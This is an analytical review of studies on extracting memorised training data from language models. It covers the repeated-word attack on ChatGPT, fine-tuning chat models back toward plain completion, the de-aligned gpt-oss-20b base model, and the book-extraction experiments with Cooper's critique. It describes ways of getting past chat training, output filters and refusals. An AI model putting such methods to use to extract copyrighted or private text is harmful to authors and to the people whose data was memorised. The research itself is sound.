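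Base models leak a good deal of training data when they start where a training document would start. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted the base model OLMo 3 32B 10,000 times with only its end-of-text token and searched its full pretraining data for matches. In 41.4% of generations, the model produced at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. Most of the longest matches were code and coding exercises that have many copies in the data. Across the three base models in the study, the rate was 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompt was the opening of a training document, but only 0.4% to 0.9% when it was an everyday sentence.

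Barmina and colleagues also gave models a boundary token and one common word, such as "The", which is close to the state that the convergence theorem predicts after a long repetition. Comma, a base model with 7 billion parameters, produced a long match in 10.9% of generations. If repetition had put LLaMA 65B in a similar state, it would probably have leaked at least once in 500 attempts, but it never did. This suggests that the reset in LLaMA was incomplete, although Barmina and colleagues tested different models and did not try repetition.

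Repeating the end-of-text token did little better than repeating a word. In Ko and colleagues' test, it produced five leaks in 500 for LLaMA 65B and four for Llama 2 70B. This is a problem for the end-of-text explanation, because the real token should reset a model at least as well as an imitation. But runs of end tokens are unusual in training data, where a document normally follows each one. LLaMA's start token is also a closer counterpart to OpenAI's end-of-text token than its end token is.

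The random tokens seem to favour the "lost" account. Prompting with 20 of them extracted about as much training text as prompting with a Wikipedia snippet, though they look nothing like the start of a document. Ko and colleagues also found that inducing uncertainty raised extraction in all three base models. But a model that has read only 20 tokens is near the beginning of a text, whatever those tokens are. Putting the same random tokens after several pages of ordinary prose would keep the prompt confusing without placing the model near the beginning. If the leaks continued, uncertainty would be the better explanation.

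ChatGPT did not provide token probabilities, so outsiders never saw whether its entropy rose before it leaked.

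## Returning chat models to plain text completion

Researchers outside OpenAI could still learn something about what chat training had left in ChatGPT. They compared it with the instruct model and trained it further on their own examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The results are relevant to the base-model explanation.

That explanation makes two claims. The first is that passages a model memorised in pretraining stay in its weights through chat training. The second is that the model also keeps its tendency to continue whatever text is in its context, and reverts to this when something disrupts the conversation. The first claim could be true without the second, since a chat model might retain every passage its base model had memorised but never return to plain text completion.

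### What preference training removes

In preference training, developers usually try to raise a model's reward, a score that estimates how highly people would rate its replies. They also penalise the model for departing from the version they started with, because a model that maximises the score alone can learn to write strange text that scores well.

For a given prompt, let $q(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to reply $y$, let $p(y)$ be the new probability and let $r(y)$ be the reward. The ideal new model makes

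$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

as large as possible. The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the probabilities have not changed and grows as they move apart, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving them. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain. This requires $r(y) - \beta \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ to have the same value for every reply, which gives

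$$p(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_z q(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}.$$

The new probability is therefore the old one times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1.

Suppose the starting model continues a prompt with a memorised passage 60% of the time, and the passage's reward is $5\beta$ lower than that of every alternative. Since $e^{-5}$ is about 0.0067, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.0067}{0.6 \times 0.0067 + 0.4} \approx 0.01.$$

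The passage has become 60 times rarer, but a user who asked 100 times would still see it about once. Reducing its probability to one in a million would take a penalty of about $14\beta$, and only an infinite penalty would reduce it to zero.

The reduction also may not affect the whole passage equally. Suppose the model's first word decides whether it recites the passage, and only the rest of the passage could plausibly follow that word. The ideal solution then makes the first word less likely and leaves the probabilities of later words unchanged, because after the first word there is no better-rated alternative to move probability to. If the model gets past the first word, it can recite the rest as confidently as before.

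The formula applies to each prompt separately, but developers can train only on the prompts they have, which in chat training are conversations in the chat template. If a context never comes up in training, such as several hundred copies of "poem", the model's behaviour there affects neither the reward nor the penalty. Because the model uses the same weights everywhere, training on conversations will also change its behaviour in other contexts, but not necessarily by much. Kwon and Zou's open models stopped acting as assistants without the chat template, which suggests that some chat training has much less effect outside its own format.

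This is an idealised picture because real training stops before it reaches the optimum and normally starts from a model that has already had instruction tuning. That tuning often includes no such penalty, so the formula limits the distance from the instruction-tuned model, not from the base model. The formula makes it plausible that chat training leaves memorised text in the model, but only experiments can show that it does.

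### What the instruct model could complete

If chat training hides memorised text without erasing it, a model with less of that training should be able to produce passages that ChatGPT normally does not. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tested this with the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had leaked after repeating a word. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it supplied the rest.

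ChatGPT gave the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and came within five tokens of it in another 4%. It had written every one of these passages before, so a lack of memorization cannot explain the failures. The instruct model gave the exact ending in 75% of cases and came within five words of it in 84%. Guessing is a poor explanation for such a high rate, since GPT-2 reached only about 6% on passages from a dataset it had not trained on.

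The researchers conclude that the two models memorised the same passages from pretraining, since OpenAI had probably tuned the models on different data. Other evidence supports this. Barbero and colleagues give two reasons why models may memorise less in later stages of training. Developers often leave the prompts in tuning examples out of the loss, so the model does not learn to predict them, and reinforcement learning seems to cause less memorisation than instruction tuning with the same amount of computation. The formula above also supports pretraining as the source. If the starting model gave a 50-token passage a probability of $10^{-15}$, the passage's reward would have to be about $34\beta$ higher than that of the alternatives for the new model to produce it half the time.

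Nasr and colleagues argue that memorised text survives chat training mainly because that training is short. Models can take several epochs to forget memorised text, and tuning is often orders of magnitude shorter than pretraining. This fits the Hubble models, which forgot passages inserted early in pretraining but had three quarters of the run to do so.

However, the test could not show whether chat training had erased some of what the base model had memorized. The researchers could include only passages that ChatGPT had leaked, which had by definition survived its chat training. Testing ChatGPT on passages extracted from the instruct model would have been a better check for losses, though any failure to complete them would have been hard to interpret.

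The 75% also does not apply to leaked passages in general, because the researchers chose the longest ones, which gave the instruct model more text to work with. The 100 longest include near-duplicates, such as four copies of a text about the actor Harry Carey. None of this can explain a gap as wide as the one between 3.5% and 75%, because both models received the same passages.

### Fine-tuning ChatGPT to continue text

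Nasr and colleagues next fine-tuned ChatGPT on 1,000 texts so that it would continue a text from its first few words instead of replying to them. In one version they used ordinary documents from The Pile, and in the other, passages that ChatGPT had leaked after repeating a word. They then gave the tuned models random Wikipedia snippets and measured how much of the output matched their corpus, excluding matches with the tuning texts. They did the same with GPT-4 and with Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, whose base models are public.

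The table gives the emission rates, from about 1,000 completions per model. The last column shows the closest available model without chat training.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on ordinary documents | Tuned on leaked passages | Without chat training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% | 2.48% (instruct model) |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% | Not available |
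| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.95% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% | 4.11% |

After ChatGPT was tuned on leaked passages, nearly a quarter of its completions contained memorised text, compared with 0.29% before. The output was also varied, since counting each 50-token sequence only once lowers the emission rate just slightly, from 16.87% to 16.61%.

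Fine-tuning is very unlikely to have put this text into the models. A thousand short examples could hardly account for such varied output, and the researchers also checked for overlap. When they used leaked passages as the tuning data, ChatGPT produced no 50-token sequences from them. GPT-4 produced 94 out of 195,382 distinct sequences, all meaningless lists of two-letter strings. Cooper, a co-author of the study, explains that the fine-tuned ChatGPT is no longer the product the public uses, but the text it leaks comes from its earlier training.

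The tuned models usually produced other text before reciting memorised text. The first memorised token came on average 71 tokens into ChatGPT's output and 104 tokens into GPT-4's. In the printed example, the model starts with the Latin name of the cranberry and describes the plant before it reaches memorised text about its medical uses. The model therefore wrote text resembling web text and drifted into a memorised passage, rather than simply reproducing the page that the Wikipedia snippet came from. ChatGPT did roughly the same after it stopped repeating a word.

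In another test, the researchers set aside some of the leaked passages, tuned ChatGPT on other texts, and prompted it with longer openings from the passages they had set aside. The tuned models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of these passages. The untuned ChatGPT did this for 3.5% of passages in the 2023 test. The samples differ because the 2023 one contained only the longest passages, but a small amount of tuning evidently brought ChatGPT to about the level of the instruct model. This is stronger evidence for the memory claim than the comparison with the instruct model, because nearly all the information in the tuned ChatGPT's weights was there before tuning.

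GPT-4 resisted the repeated-word prompt, but its emission rate rose to 4.8% after fine-tuning, even when the tuning data were ordinary documents. Its resistance to the prompt therefore does not show that it had memorised less or that OpenAI had removed more.

Output filters, like chat training, can hide memorised text. When GPT-3.5 began to reproduce a *New York Times* article named in the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, a filter apparently stopped the output after a few tokens. The fine-tuned GPT-4 models had no such filter and could continue many of the articles named in the lawsuit from the title and the first 400 characters. They did less well with randomly chosen articles from the same period.

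### Restoring the base model or teaching it to recite

The researchers designed the experiment to make ChatGPT return to its pretraining objective. If that was the experiment's only effect, the tuned model should emit about as much memorised text as the base model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this for ChatGPT, but the two kinds of tuning data give a partial answer.

With ordinary documents, the tuned ChatGPT produced memorised text at a higher rate than the instruct model. The difference is unlikely to be chance, since about 102 of its completions contained memorised text, roughly twice as many as the instruct model's. But the instruct model is not a true base model, and the tuned ChatGPT's rate of 4.27% is close to that of the Llama 2 70B base model, so it is plausible for a large model that has returned to its original behaviour.

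Removing ChatGPT's chat habits probably does not fully explain the 16.87% recitation rate, because none of the base models in the study came close to it. All 1,000 tuning examples were leaked passages the model had already memorised, so the training may also have rewarded recitation itself, or favoured the kinds of page that models tend to memorise, such as terms of service and lists. In either case, ChatGPT must already have memorised the text it recited. The 16.87% is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT had retained memorised training data, but poor evidence that tuning returned it to the behaviour of a base model, which does not normally recite so much.

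Researchers could settle whether such tuning only restores base behaviour by tuning a true base model on passages it had leaked. If so, the model's emission rate should stay about the same. A rise well above the starting rate would mean the tuning had taught the model to recite. The public Llama 2 base models would have been suitable for this control, but the study reports no such run.

Book experiments also suggest that the tuning data matters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o produced long passages from a novel after tuning on real novels, but virtually none after tuning on synthetic stories. Cooper objects that such a comparison varies the tuning data but not whether the model had seen the book, so it cannot show how much of the book the model had memorised. The same caution applies to ChatGPT, which had memorised the same text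 before both kinds of tuning, yet produced four times as much text after one as after the other.

The Llama 2 results are the main evidence that tuning does not simply turn a chat model back into its base model. The researchers had the base models for comparison here, and no tuned chat model matched its base model's emission rate. Tuning on leaked passages recovered 43% of that rate at 7 billion parameters, 68% at 13 billion and 35% at 70 billion. These figures overstate the return to base behavior if tuning on leaked passages also teaches a model to recite. Tuning on ordinary documents, a fairer test, recovered only about 9%, 7% and 3%. The 3% figure rests on about four completions, but the true share would have to be many times higher to match the base model.

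The shortfall has several possible explanations. Chat training may have erased some of the memorised passages, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to undo the chat training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the researchers tuned Llama 2 with a common method that trains a small add-on to the weights, which may be less effective than OpenAI's. The leaked passages also came from ChatGPT, and Llama 2 may not have memorised all of them. Nasr and colleagues think that stronger methods might recover more. The emission rate does not show which explanation is right, because it would be low both for a model that had lost the passages and for one that still wrote like an assistant. A more informative test would be to give the tuned chat model the openings of passages that its base model can complete.

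### How deep fine-tuning goes

Research on the general effects of fine-tuning gives some independent support to the base-model explanation, though most of it measures skills, tone or safety rather than memorised text.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) sorts the arguments for it into three groups: a model needs few examples to adapt, it needs changes to few parameters, and developers can get similar results by steering its output without any training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability.

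The paper tries to resolve the dispute by comparing how long a program must be to get a given level of performance out of different versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. The versions come from before training, after pretraining and after the later stages. Strong performance was already possible after pretraining, but the later stages made the necessary program much shorter. If chat training can shorten the program needed for some outputs, it might lengthen the program needed for others, including memorised text, without making them impossible to produce. The study did not test this.

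Other results suggest that alignment also changes some abilities at a deeper level. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the shallow part of what a model learns in alignment, which mostly affects its choice of words, and adds only that part to the base model. This was enough to make the base model's answers safe and free of toxic language. However, the base model still did worse than the fully aligned one on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and its probabilities never fully matched the aligned model's. Declining to recite memorised text looks more like safety behaviour than like arithmetic, which would make it shallow, but this is an inference from similar cases.

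Ji and colleagues go further and argue that models tend to spring back. In Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they compare a model to two springs joined end to end. The pretraining data corresponds to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a loose one, so when further training disturbs the model, the loose spring gives way first. If $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the change in how far the model's output departs from it, they derive

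$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}| \times \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}| \times \Delta_{\text{alignment}}.$$

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data should deteriorate 10,000 times as much.

The derivation treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, ignoring the order of training. That order matters a great deal for memorised text, as the Hubble passages show, and alignment data has the advantage of coming last. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is its assumption that the data follows a particular statistical distribution.

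Their experiments give more direct evidence. In one, they tuned Llama base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on instructions, saved versions along the way, and then trained each version on the answers of another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 when the later version imitated the earlier one and 0.202 the other way round, though in other cases the gap was only 0.0002. They conclude that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But part of the loss depends only on how predictable the answers are, regardless of which model imitates them. If the earlier versions gave more predictable answers, the loss from imitating them would be lower even if the models had no tendency to return.

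In the other experiment, the researchers tuned models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models with the most positive training did best at first but declined fastest before levelling off. The decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This fits a return to pretraining behaviour, but training on negative examples would cause a decline anyway, and a model that had merely learned the new examples would also level off. Tuning on neutral text unrelated to either set of examples would be a cleaner test.

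According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), a later paper on the same theory, the tuning examples that pull an aligned model back towards pretraining most strongly are those it predicts badly. ChatGPT should generally predict ordinary documents worse than passages it has memorised, at least after the first few words. Tuning on ordinary documents should therefore have restored its base behaviour more fully, yet tuning on leaked passages released four times as much text. If the paper's prediction holds for memorised text, this result is another sign that the extra text came from learning to recite.

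### A base model from gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, tried to undo the training OpenAI had given gpt-oss-20b after pretraining. OpenAI had just released the model, which has public weights and 21 billion parameters, but only in a form trained to follow instructions and reason step by step. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), Morris first tried and failed to bring out the base model with prompts. He then reasoned that if the weights still held most of what the model had learned in pretraining, a small adjustment should restore its original behaviour. He trained the equivalent of 0.3% of the parameters on about 20,000 web documents.

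The resulting model, *gpt-oss-20b-base*, behaves much like a base model. In the examples Morris published with it under the name jxm, it continues "What is the capital of France?" with a list of other quiz questions instead of an answer. Morris also tested it on six excerpts from copyrighted books, and it reproduced three word for word.

The model is unlikely to have learned these texts from 20,000 web pages, so they support the claim that it remembered them. But six excerpts are very few, and VentureBeat does not report how long they were or whether the original gpt-oss-20b could recite any of them. When given the first line of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", the model continued correctly for two lines, went wrong in the fourth and then made up the rest. A base model of this size might be expected to know such a widely copied poem, but without the real base model there is no way to tell whether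 the error comes from pretraining, OpenAI's later training or Morris's adjustment.

The same weights now support both the old behaviour and the chat behaviour, and the format of the text strongly influences which one appears. In the chat template, the model still works as a chat assistant, though probably somewhat worse than before. Text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant can also make it answer like a polite chatbot. This is what one would expect if chat training mainly affects contexts that look like chat. It also fits a less favourable explanation, that Morris taught the model a new behaviour for plain text and left the rest alone.

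Replying to critics, Morris said he had recovered the base model's distribution, meaning its probabilities for the next token, "with some error". He does not claim to have recovered the original weights. Even the weaker claim depends on gpt-oss-20b's pretraining data. Some developers believe that OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models largely on synthetic data, which would fit their leaning towards programming and mathematics in Kwon and Zou's test. If the base model had the same leaning, tuning gpt-oss-20b on web pages would have moved it towards ordinary web text and away from the base model. Only OpenAI can measure the error, because it has not released the base model.

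## One model before and after chat training: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released both the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and the chat version, called Instruct. Outsiders can therefore compare the model before and after chat training, which they can't do with ChatGPT. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues published a study of fine-tuning and copyrighted books, since revised, that uses the two versions to see how chat training affects a model's memory of books.

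The study compared the base model, the Instruct version, and the Instruct version after fine-tuning on novels by an author who had not written the test books. The base model reproduced much of the test books. The Instruct version scored close to the study's baseline for aligned models. After fine-tuning, it reproduced most of what the base model could.

The base-model explanation predicts this pattern. The recovery also looks more complete than in Nasr and colleagues' tests on Llama 2. But the two studies measured different things, and the Llama 3.1 result relies mainly on a measure that Cooper has since criticized.

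### From plot summaries to book text

Liu and colleagues mainly studied three other models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. They cut books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at half its length, keeping the sentences in order. They fine-tuned each model to expand these summaries into the original text, then tested it on summaries of excerpts from 81 books, by 47 authors, that were not in the tuning data. The models wrote 100 versions of every test excerpt.

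Each prompt described a scene, and the model had to produce the author's wording from that description. This differs from giving the model the true opening of a text, because the prompts contained no passage to continue.

To score the results, the researchers looked for every run of at least five words that a version shared with the book. They removed any five-word stretch that also appeared in the prompt and pooled the remaining matches from all the versions. The score, which they call book memorisation coverage, is

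$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words of the book inside at least one remaining match}}{\text{words in the book}}.$$

Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage, and its longest verbatim run in any book was 26 words. Fine-tuned models averaged 35% on other books by the author they were tuned on. Models tuned only on Haruki Murakami averaged 49% on books by 32 other authors, probably because those books include more bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity. The highest score was 92%, for GPT-4o on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and the longest verbatim run was 467 words of *The Hunger Games*.

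The choice of author for the tuning data had little effect on coverage. When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors for five test books, coverage differed by about 3% on average.

### Old novels and synthetic stories

Liu and colleagues also varied the kind of tuning data, using Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as tuning on Murakami's. Stories written by a language model worked much less well, even though the researchers used as many of them as Murakami excerpts.

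The table gives the scores for synthetic stories and for Murakami. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o's coverage of this book was 6.3% and its longest run was 18 words.

| Model | Tuning data | Coverage | Longest run (words) | Runs of more than 20 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Synthetic stories | 19.4% | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Murakami | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Synthetic stories | 28.2% | 64 | 26 |
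| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Murakami | 70.8% | 326 | 589 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Synthetic stories | 20.3% | 90 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Murakami | 50.6% | 244 | 142 |

The researchers describe the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction". That is fair for GPT-4o's long runs, but even with synthetic stories, Gemini and DeepSeek each produced at least one run of memorised text well above the usual standard of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

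Their explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not. On this view, tuning a model on text it has already seen reactivates what it learned in pretraining, including books unrelated to the tuning data. That would fit the finding that ChatGPT leaked more after tuning on leaked passages than after tuning on ordinary documents. However, the ordinary documents came from The Pile, which ChatGPT had probably seen too. If it had, prior exposure alone cannot explain the difference, and how well the model had memorised the tuning text may matter more.

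Unlike Woolf's novels, the synthetic stories were also written by a machine, in a style that is not that of a literary novel, and the prompts attributed them to an invented author. Any of these differences might make a model tuned on them less likely to recite a real novel. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers could tune a model on human novels published after its training data ends. If those worked as well as Woolf's, the model would not need to have seen the tuning text before. One test book is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion, especially a book that all three models had memorised so well.

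### Cooper's objections

In September 2026, Cooper published a detailed critique after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing the study. Cooper argues that the coverage score is not a valid measure of memorisation.

The first objection is that five words are too few. Suppose a model that has never seen a book gives each correct next word a probability of one half, and has one chance per version to write a particular run. The probability of producing a five-word run at least once in 100 versions is

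$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^5}\right)^{100} \approx 96\%.$$

For a run of 37 words, the same calculation gives a probability of less than one in a billion. Real probabilities vary from word to word, but a short match is weak evidence, and it is even weaker when it is found among 100 versions.

Other details of the scoring raise coverage further. The software splits "don't" into two words, so some five-word matches contain fewer than five ordinary words. It also compares each version with the whole book and marks every place a matching phrase occurs. Cooper counts 24 of 243 book and model combinations in which coverage was between 20% and 51% although no version contained more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

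Coverage can be misleading because books with similar scores can have runs of very different lengths. In the published scores, GPT-4o tuned on Murakami had 43% coverage of Ali Hazelwood's *The Love Hypothesis* and 41% of Elizabeth Gilbert's *Eat Pray Love*. Its longest run was 17 words for the first book and 171 for the second, which had 152 runs of more than 20 words.

Cooper's second objection is that the summaries can leak the text. They supply names, events and sometimes exact phrases, and removing five-word overlaps with the prompt does not rule out the model reassembling that material. For example, a summary might turn the invented novel sentence "Before dawn Ruth carried the lamp down to the harbour and waited for the ferry" into "Ruth takes a lamp to the harbour before dawn, where she waits for the ferry."

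One of the model's versions includes the sentence "It was still cold when Ruth carried the lamp down to the harbour", which shares an eight-word run with the novel. The longest part of that run that also appears in the summary is "to the harbour", so the software removes nothing. Another version includes "She sat on the wall and waited for the ferry", which adds a five-word match. Together the matches cover 13 of the 15 words in the novel's sentence, or 87%, although neither version reproduces the sentence and a competent writer could have produced both from the summary.

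GPT-4o's instructions pushed it further in this direction. According to Cooper, the released code includes an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in the order given. Cooper did not find this instruction in the code for the other two models. This difference also makes the three models harder to compare.

The third objection concerns negative controls, which are tests on material that should give a negative result. Cooper would run the whole procedure, including its own summaries, on books published after the models' training data ends. The models cannot have memorised those books, so any coverage would be a false positive. The comparison with synthetic stories does not fill this gap because it changes only the tuning data, and tuning on literary novels might make a model better at turning a summary into novel-like prose. Cooper also points out that 19.4% coverage cannot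 be treated as near-zero extraction in a control and as memorisation of a fifth of a book elsewhere.

Cooper's remaining objections are about copyright. The study does not report its costs, which Cooper estimates at $11,500 or more for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. For that money, a reader would get scattered fragments and need the original book to put them in order. This is a good argument against treating the output as a substitute for buying the book, but a model can have memorised a text even if extracting it is expensive.

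### The reply in the revised paper

The revised paper adds two controls for chance matches. For each of the 30 test books in the same-author experiments, Liu and colleagues picked three unrelated books. On average, the text of an unrelated book covered 0.9% of the test book, while the text that the fine-tuned models had written from the unrelated book's summaries covered 11.1%.

They conclude that the fine-tuned models' scores reflect real memorisation, because both figures are far below them. But the 11.1%, which comes from a fine-tuned model writing about the wrong book, is nearly a third of the 35% average for the same 30 books. It is also higher than the 7.0% that GPT-4o averages on those books without fine-tuning (calculated from the published scores), even though GPT-4o was working from summaries of the right books. Some of the gain after fine-tuning must therefore come from a change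 of style. The printed examples make this plausible, since the untuned GPT-4o uses many ornate phrases that the novelists would not have used.

These controls also cannot detect leakage, because the models never saw a summary of the book they were scored against. Another test in the paper comes closer to detecting it. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the test correlates a summary's overlap with its excerpt with the length of the longest verbatim run the model produced. The correlations are all between −0.09 and 0.09. This is good evidence that leakage does not produce the long runs, though Cooper had not suggested that it does. It is weak evidence about runs of five to nine words, because the test uses only the longest run for each excerpt.

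The most useful addition is a breakdown of coverage by the length of the runs. In the experiments with models tuned on Murakami, 76.6% of coverage came from runs of five to nine words and 5.6% from runs of 50 words or more. Applied to the average coverage of 49%, these shares give a rough division of a typical book:

| Length of run | Share of coverage | Approximate share of the book |
| --- | --- | --- |
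| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 37% |
| 10 to 49 words | 17.8% | 9% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 3% |

The breakdown largely supports Cooper's first objection. Only about 3% of an average book meets a standard slightly stricter than the usual one, and most of the headline figure comes from matches that could be memorised fragments, coincidences or rearranged summaries. The memorised share is probably well above 3%, since a model that recites a page with a word changed every few lines produces many short runs. But without the control on new books, we can't reliably estimate how far above.

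### What the long passages establish

Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorised earlier, and that the longest verbatim passages are real extraction. Nobody could reconstruct 400 consecutive words of a novel from a summary half as long. The tuning data did not contain the test books, so the models must have learned these passages before Liu and colleagues tuned them.

Another result, which Cooper's critique does not discuss, strengthens this conclusion. The models often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized. This was true of 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. GPT-4o produced one passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* in response to 23 different summaries. Of 13,263 misplaced runs, 38% came from more than 50 excerpts away, which is at least 15,000 words. A summary of one scene is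 very unlikely to leak the exact wording of another scene that far away.

The misplaced passages were also 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be in the tenth of the book closest in meaning to the prompt. This may help explain how a chat model can start reciting a passage without being given its opening. If the prompt or the model's own writing is on a similar enough subject, the model can move from there into memorised text. The fine-tuned ChatGPT also began reciting memorised passages after writing text of its own.

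The researchers also found some evidence of how the text got into the weights. Average coverage had a rank correlation of 0.70 with a book's number of ratings on Goodreads. Popular books have more copies and quotations online, so this fits the link between duplicates and memorisation. The researchers searched two large web collections for the 50 longest passages from each book and found no exact match for 61% of them, or for 26% when they ignored capitals and punctuation. They think the models probably also trained on complete pirated books, since two known pirate collections together include 80 of the 81 titles. These findings don't show how many epochs any developer used.

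Liu and colleagues also report that the three models memorised nearly the same parts of each book, which they attribute to shared training data. This is less convincing because it relies on five-word matches and all three models worked from the same summaries. If those summaries contained wording from the books, every model would produce matches in the same places.

### The Llama comparison reconsidered

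The figures for Llama 3.1 405B are three coverage scores and one measure of run length. The comparison therefore depends largely on coverage, a disputed metric, and some of the three scores are more open to dispute than others.

An earlier experiment on the smaller Llama 3.1 70B also supports the finding that the base model memorised a lot of its training data. The 70B model wrote out the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, and Cooper reproduces a long extract. That experiment used a far stricter standard than five-word matches. Larger models generally memorise more, so it would be surprising if the 405-billion-parameter base model had memorised little.

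How much memorisation fine-tuning recovered is much less certain, because tuning on novels also increases accidental matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model scored 50%, the Instruct version 10% and the fine-tuned version 40%. Fine-tuning would seem to have restored 30 of the 40 points lost, or 75%. But if 10 of those 30 points were accidental matches from more novel-like prose, it would really have restored only 20, or half. The finding that fine-tuning brought back "most" of the memorisation is therefore unreliable.

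The direction of the result is more certain. Long runs of text from GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek show that chat models can keep large amounts of memorised text and output it after a little tuning, and there is no obvious reason why Llama would differ. But a chat model that keeps many passages may still have lost others. To measure the loss, researchers could give Llama's base and tuned versions the same book openings and count only memorised continuations of 50 tokens or more.

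The experiment supports the claim that memorised text survives chat training. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 405B a new task, writing fiction from summaries. They did not disrupt a conversation, for example by asking the model to repeat a word, so the experiment does not test whether disruption makes a chat model fall back on plain text completion.

### Chat models that recited on request

The Instruct version's low score may also depend on the prompt. A summary encourages a chat model to write something new, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model would refuse or fail to recite the text. For example, Liu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning, behaved like GPT-4o and reproduced little from summaries. But in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave it the opening of *Harry Potter and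 the Sorcerer's Stone* and asked it to continue word for word.

Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced long passages of the novel without fine-tuning or any trick to get around their safeguards. When repeatedly asked to continue, Gemini reproduced 76.8% of the book almost verbatim and Grok 70.3%, counting only long passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would not comply without such a trick. These tests took place in August and September 2025, and most attempts on other books recovered far less. Still, they show that some developers' chat models suppressed memorised text more firmly than others.

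Google also relied partly on a filter outside the model's weights. When Liu and colleagues used their fine-tuned Gemini, the service often returned an empty reply with a code indicating recitation and the name of the book.
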